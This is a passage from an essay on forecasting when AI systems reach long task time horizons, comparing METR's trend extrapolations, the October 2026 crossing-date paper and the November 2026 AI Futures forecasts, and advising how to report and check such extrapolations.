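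The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that people strongly disagree about how much faster than exponential the trend should be, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. A work-year horizon would take 19 months to reach if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 34 months if each takes 10% more. The measurements so far fit both, so a standard deviation can't be used to choose between them.

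Finally, a pause in AI development would delay every threshold by at least the length of the pause. METR's past measurements give no evidence of how likely a pause is.

### METR's range for a one-month horizon

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues randomly changed the human times to test how sensitive their projected date for a one-month time horizon was. For the same test, they also resampled the tasks, runs and models, and varied choices in the analysis, such as how much weight to give large families of similar tasks.

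The paper's central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. It gives two different end dates for that interval, mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2030 in the discussion. The mid-2030 date fits the stated width better.

The interval covers more kinds of measurement error than the running example does, and refitting the trend each time accounts for the correlation. But the interval leaves out changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, to which the authors attribute most of their uncertainty. If "most" means more than half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), an interval that included both would be at least 2.8 years wide instead of two.

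They show separately that if growth continues at its 2024–2025 pace, about half of the probability falls in late 2026 and 2027, before the main interval begins. They had little confidence in this faster trend because only seven frontier models came out in that period. In his later note for METR, Thomas Kwa still gives the date as 2030.

### The October 2026 crossing dates

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, extend METR's trend to ask when companies might write their own software instead of buying it. They fit one line to frontier models released since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days, and another to those released since 2019. They follow METR's rule of leaving out models above 16 hours, and extend each line to a workday, a work-week, a work-month and a work-year:

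| Threshold | Success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

At 50% success, the two trends reach a work-week 11 months apart and a work-month 14 months apart. If they continue for another 3.6 doublings, the faster trend reaches a work-year in about December 2028 and the slower one in about August 2030, 20 months later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the work-month by a year on the faster trend and by 21 months on the slower one.

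Malo and colleagues give an interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for the work-month at 50%. They resampled the models 10,000 times, refitted the line each time, and took the 5th to 95th percentiles, so the interval shows how much the date depends on which models are in the fit. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's limited sample of tasks, as they acknowledge. It also leaves out the choice of window, and their own slower trend gives a date nine months after the interval ends. They reasonably call their dates an extrapolation and not a forecast, but many readers will still take the interval as the range of plausible dates.

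These dates are later than those in the running example. If a model reached 16 hours in April 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months puts the work-month in April 2027, five months before their date. Their longer doubling time explains about half of the difference. The rest arises because their line is at only about 11 hours in April 2026, not 16. A fitted line is less sensitive to one lucky measurement, but if growth has sped up, it will underestimate the time horizons of the newest models.

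They also tested the method on past data by fitting a trend to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6, or 1.8 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that is almost eight months of progress.

As with Cotra's forecast, all the misses come from one burst of growth. Models also count as frontier models only if they do unusually well, which favours high readings. Even so, the test shows that a good fit to past models is weak evidence of how fast the next ones will improve. The interval of ten months around September 2027 does not allow for another miss of this kind.

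The interval for the faster trend in the October paper ends by mid-2028, when the 2025 interval begins. Both groups extended a straight line on the same kind of chart to 167 hours at the same success rate. The main difference is that the older forecast uses growth since 2019 and the newer one uses growth since 2023. The October paper's slower trend gives November 2028, well inside the 2025 interval.

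### The AI Futures forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly due to its own AI. They calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

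The people who judged "probably in 2027" can take any kind of error into account, including errors that resampling would miss, but readers can't tell how much each error contributed. Their forecast isn't expressed as a time horizon, so errors in METR's human times affect it much less, though METR's wide range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3, matters a great deal.

The forecast came out just under 14 months before the end of 2027. With a constant twofold speed-up, that period would contain as much progress as 27 months at the old pace. A 1.3-fold speed-up would give 18 months' worth, and a threefold speed-up would give 41. If the milestone needs another two years of progress at the old pace, it arrives in 2027 with a twofold speed-up but not with a 1.3-fold one. A speed-up that keeps growing would bring the milestone closer in every case.

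When a forecast assumes no slowdown, the overall chance of reaching the milestone also depends on how likely a slowdown is. For example, if a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45%.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance for 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to the milestone existed by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the update but asks why people needed METR's report to make it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. That question is worth asking whenever a forecast moves a lot after one new document, because the new evidence may be that strong, or the forecaster may have ignored evidence that was already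 available.

### How to report an extrapolation

A useful forecast starts with a threshold that specifies the number of hours, the success rate, the kind of task, and whose working time the hours measure.

The data end at 30 hours, so in the running example the last 2.5 doublings to a work-month, or the last 6.1 to a work-year, are extrapolated. On a chart, the line should change from solid to dashed at 30 hours, or at 16 hours if the change is meant to show where measurements stop being reliable.

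The forecaster should then show the results for several fitting windows and shapes. For a work-year, starting from 16 hours, they are:

| Trend since | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 2023 | 22 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 2019 | 33 months | 45 months | 61 months |

For a work-month, the same nine combinations give 9 to 25 months. These values aren't equally likely, and a forecaster who favours some of them should explain why. But the table shows that the range of 17 to 33 months covered only one view of the trend.

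The whole forecast fits in a short paragraph:

If the 50% time horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, AI systems will, sometime between July 2027 and May 2031, complete half of METR-style software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 2,000 hours. The date depends on the period used to fit the trend and on whether growth speeds up or slows down. The data behind this range include no tasks longer than 30 hours. The range doesn't account for errors in the starting horizon or in human completion times, changes in difficulty beyond 30 hours, differences between these tasks and ordinary work, or any pause in AI development.

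A range is less satisfying than a single date, but readers can see which assumptions would change it. Someone who thinks the starting horizon was 32 hours can subtract one doubling, and someone who cares about 80% success can add two or more.

### How to judge one

A reader can do much of the checking by dividing the threshold by the length of the longest task with a measured human time, then taking the base-2 logarithm. The result is the number of doublings that rest on extrapolation alone. Multiplying it by a plausible error in the doubling time gives the minimum width of the range. With six doublings and an error of one month in each, the date could be off by six months, so a work-year forecast with a margin of two months is far too precise.

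It also helps to look for a reasonable alternative that falls outside the stated interval. The slower trend in the October paper does, as does the 2024–2025 trend in METR's 2025 paper. Both papers include this information, but a reader who remembers only the main interval will miss it.

A test on past data is more useful if the forecaster uses the result to adjust later forecasts. When an earlier trend underestimates eight models in a row, the next forecast should either allow for faster growth or have a wider interval.

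The best way to check the trends is to test their short-term predictions. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, the trends since 2024, 2023 and 2019 predict horizons of about 275, 110 and 58 hours in April 2027. These are far enough apart that a decent measurement could rule out at least one of them, long before anyone can check predictions about work-year horizons. TH1.1 can't provide that measurement, because its result in all three cases would be "at least 16 hours".
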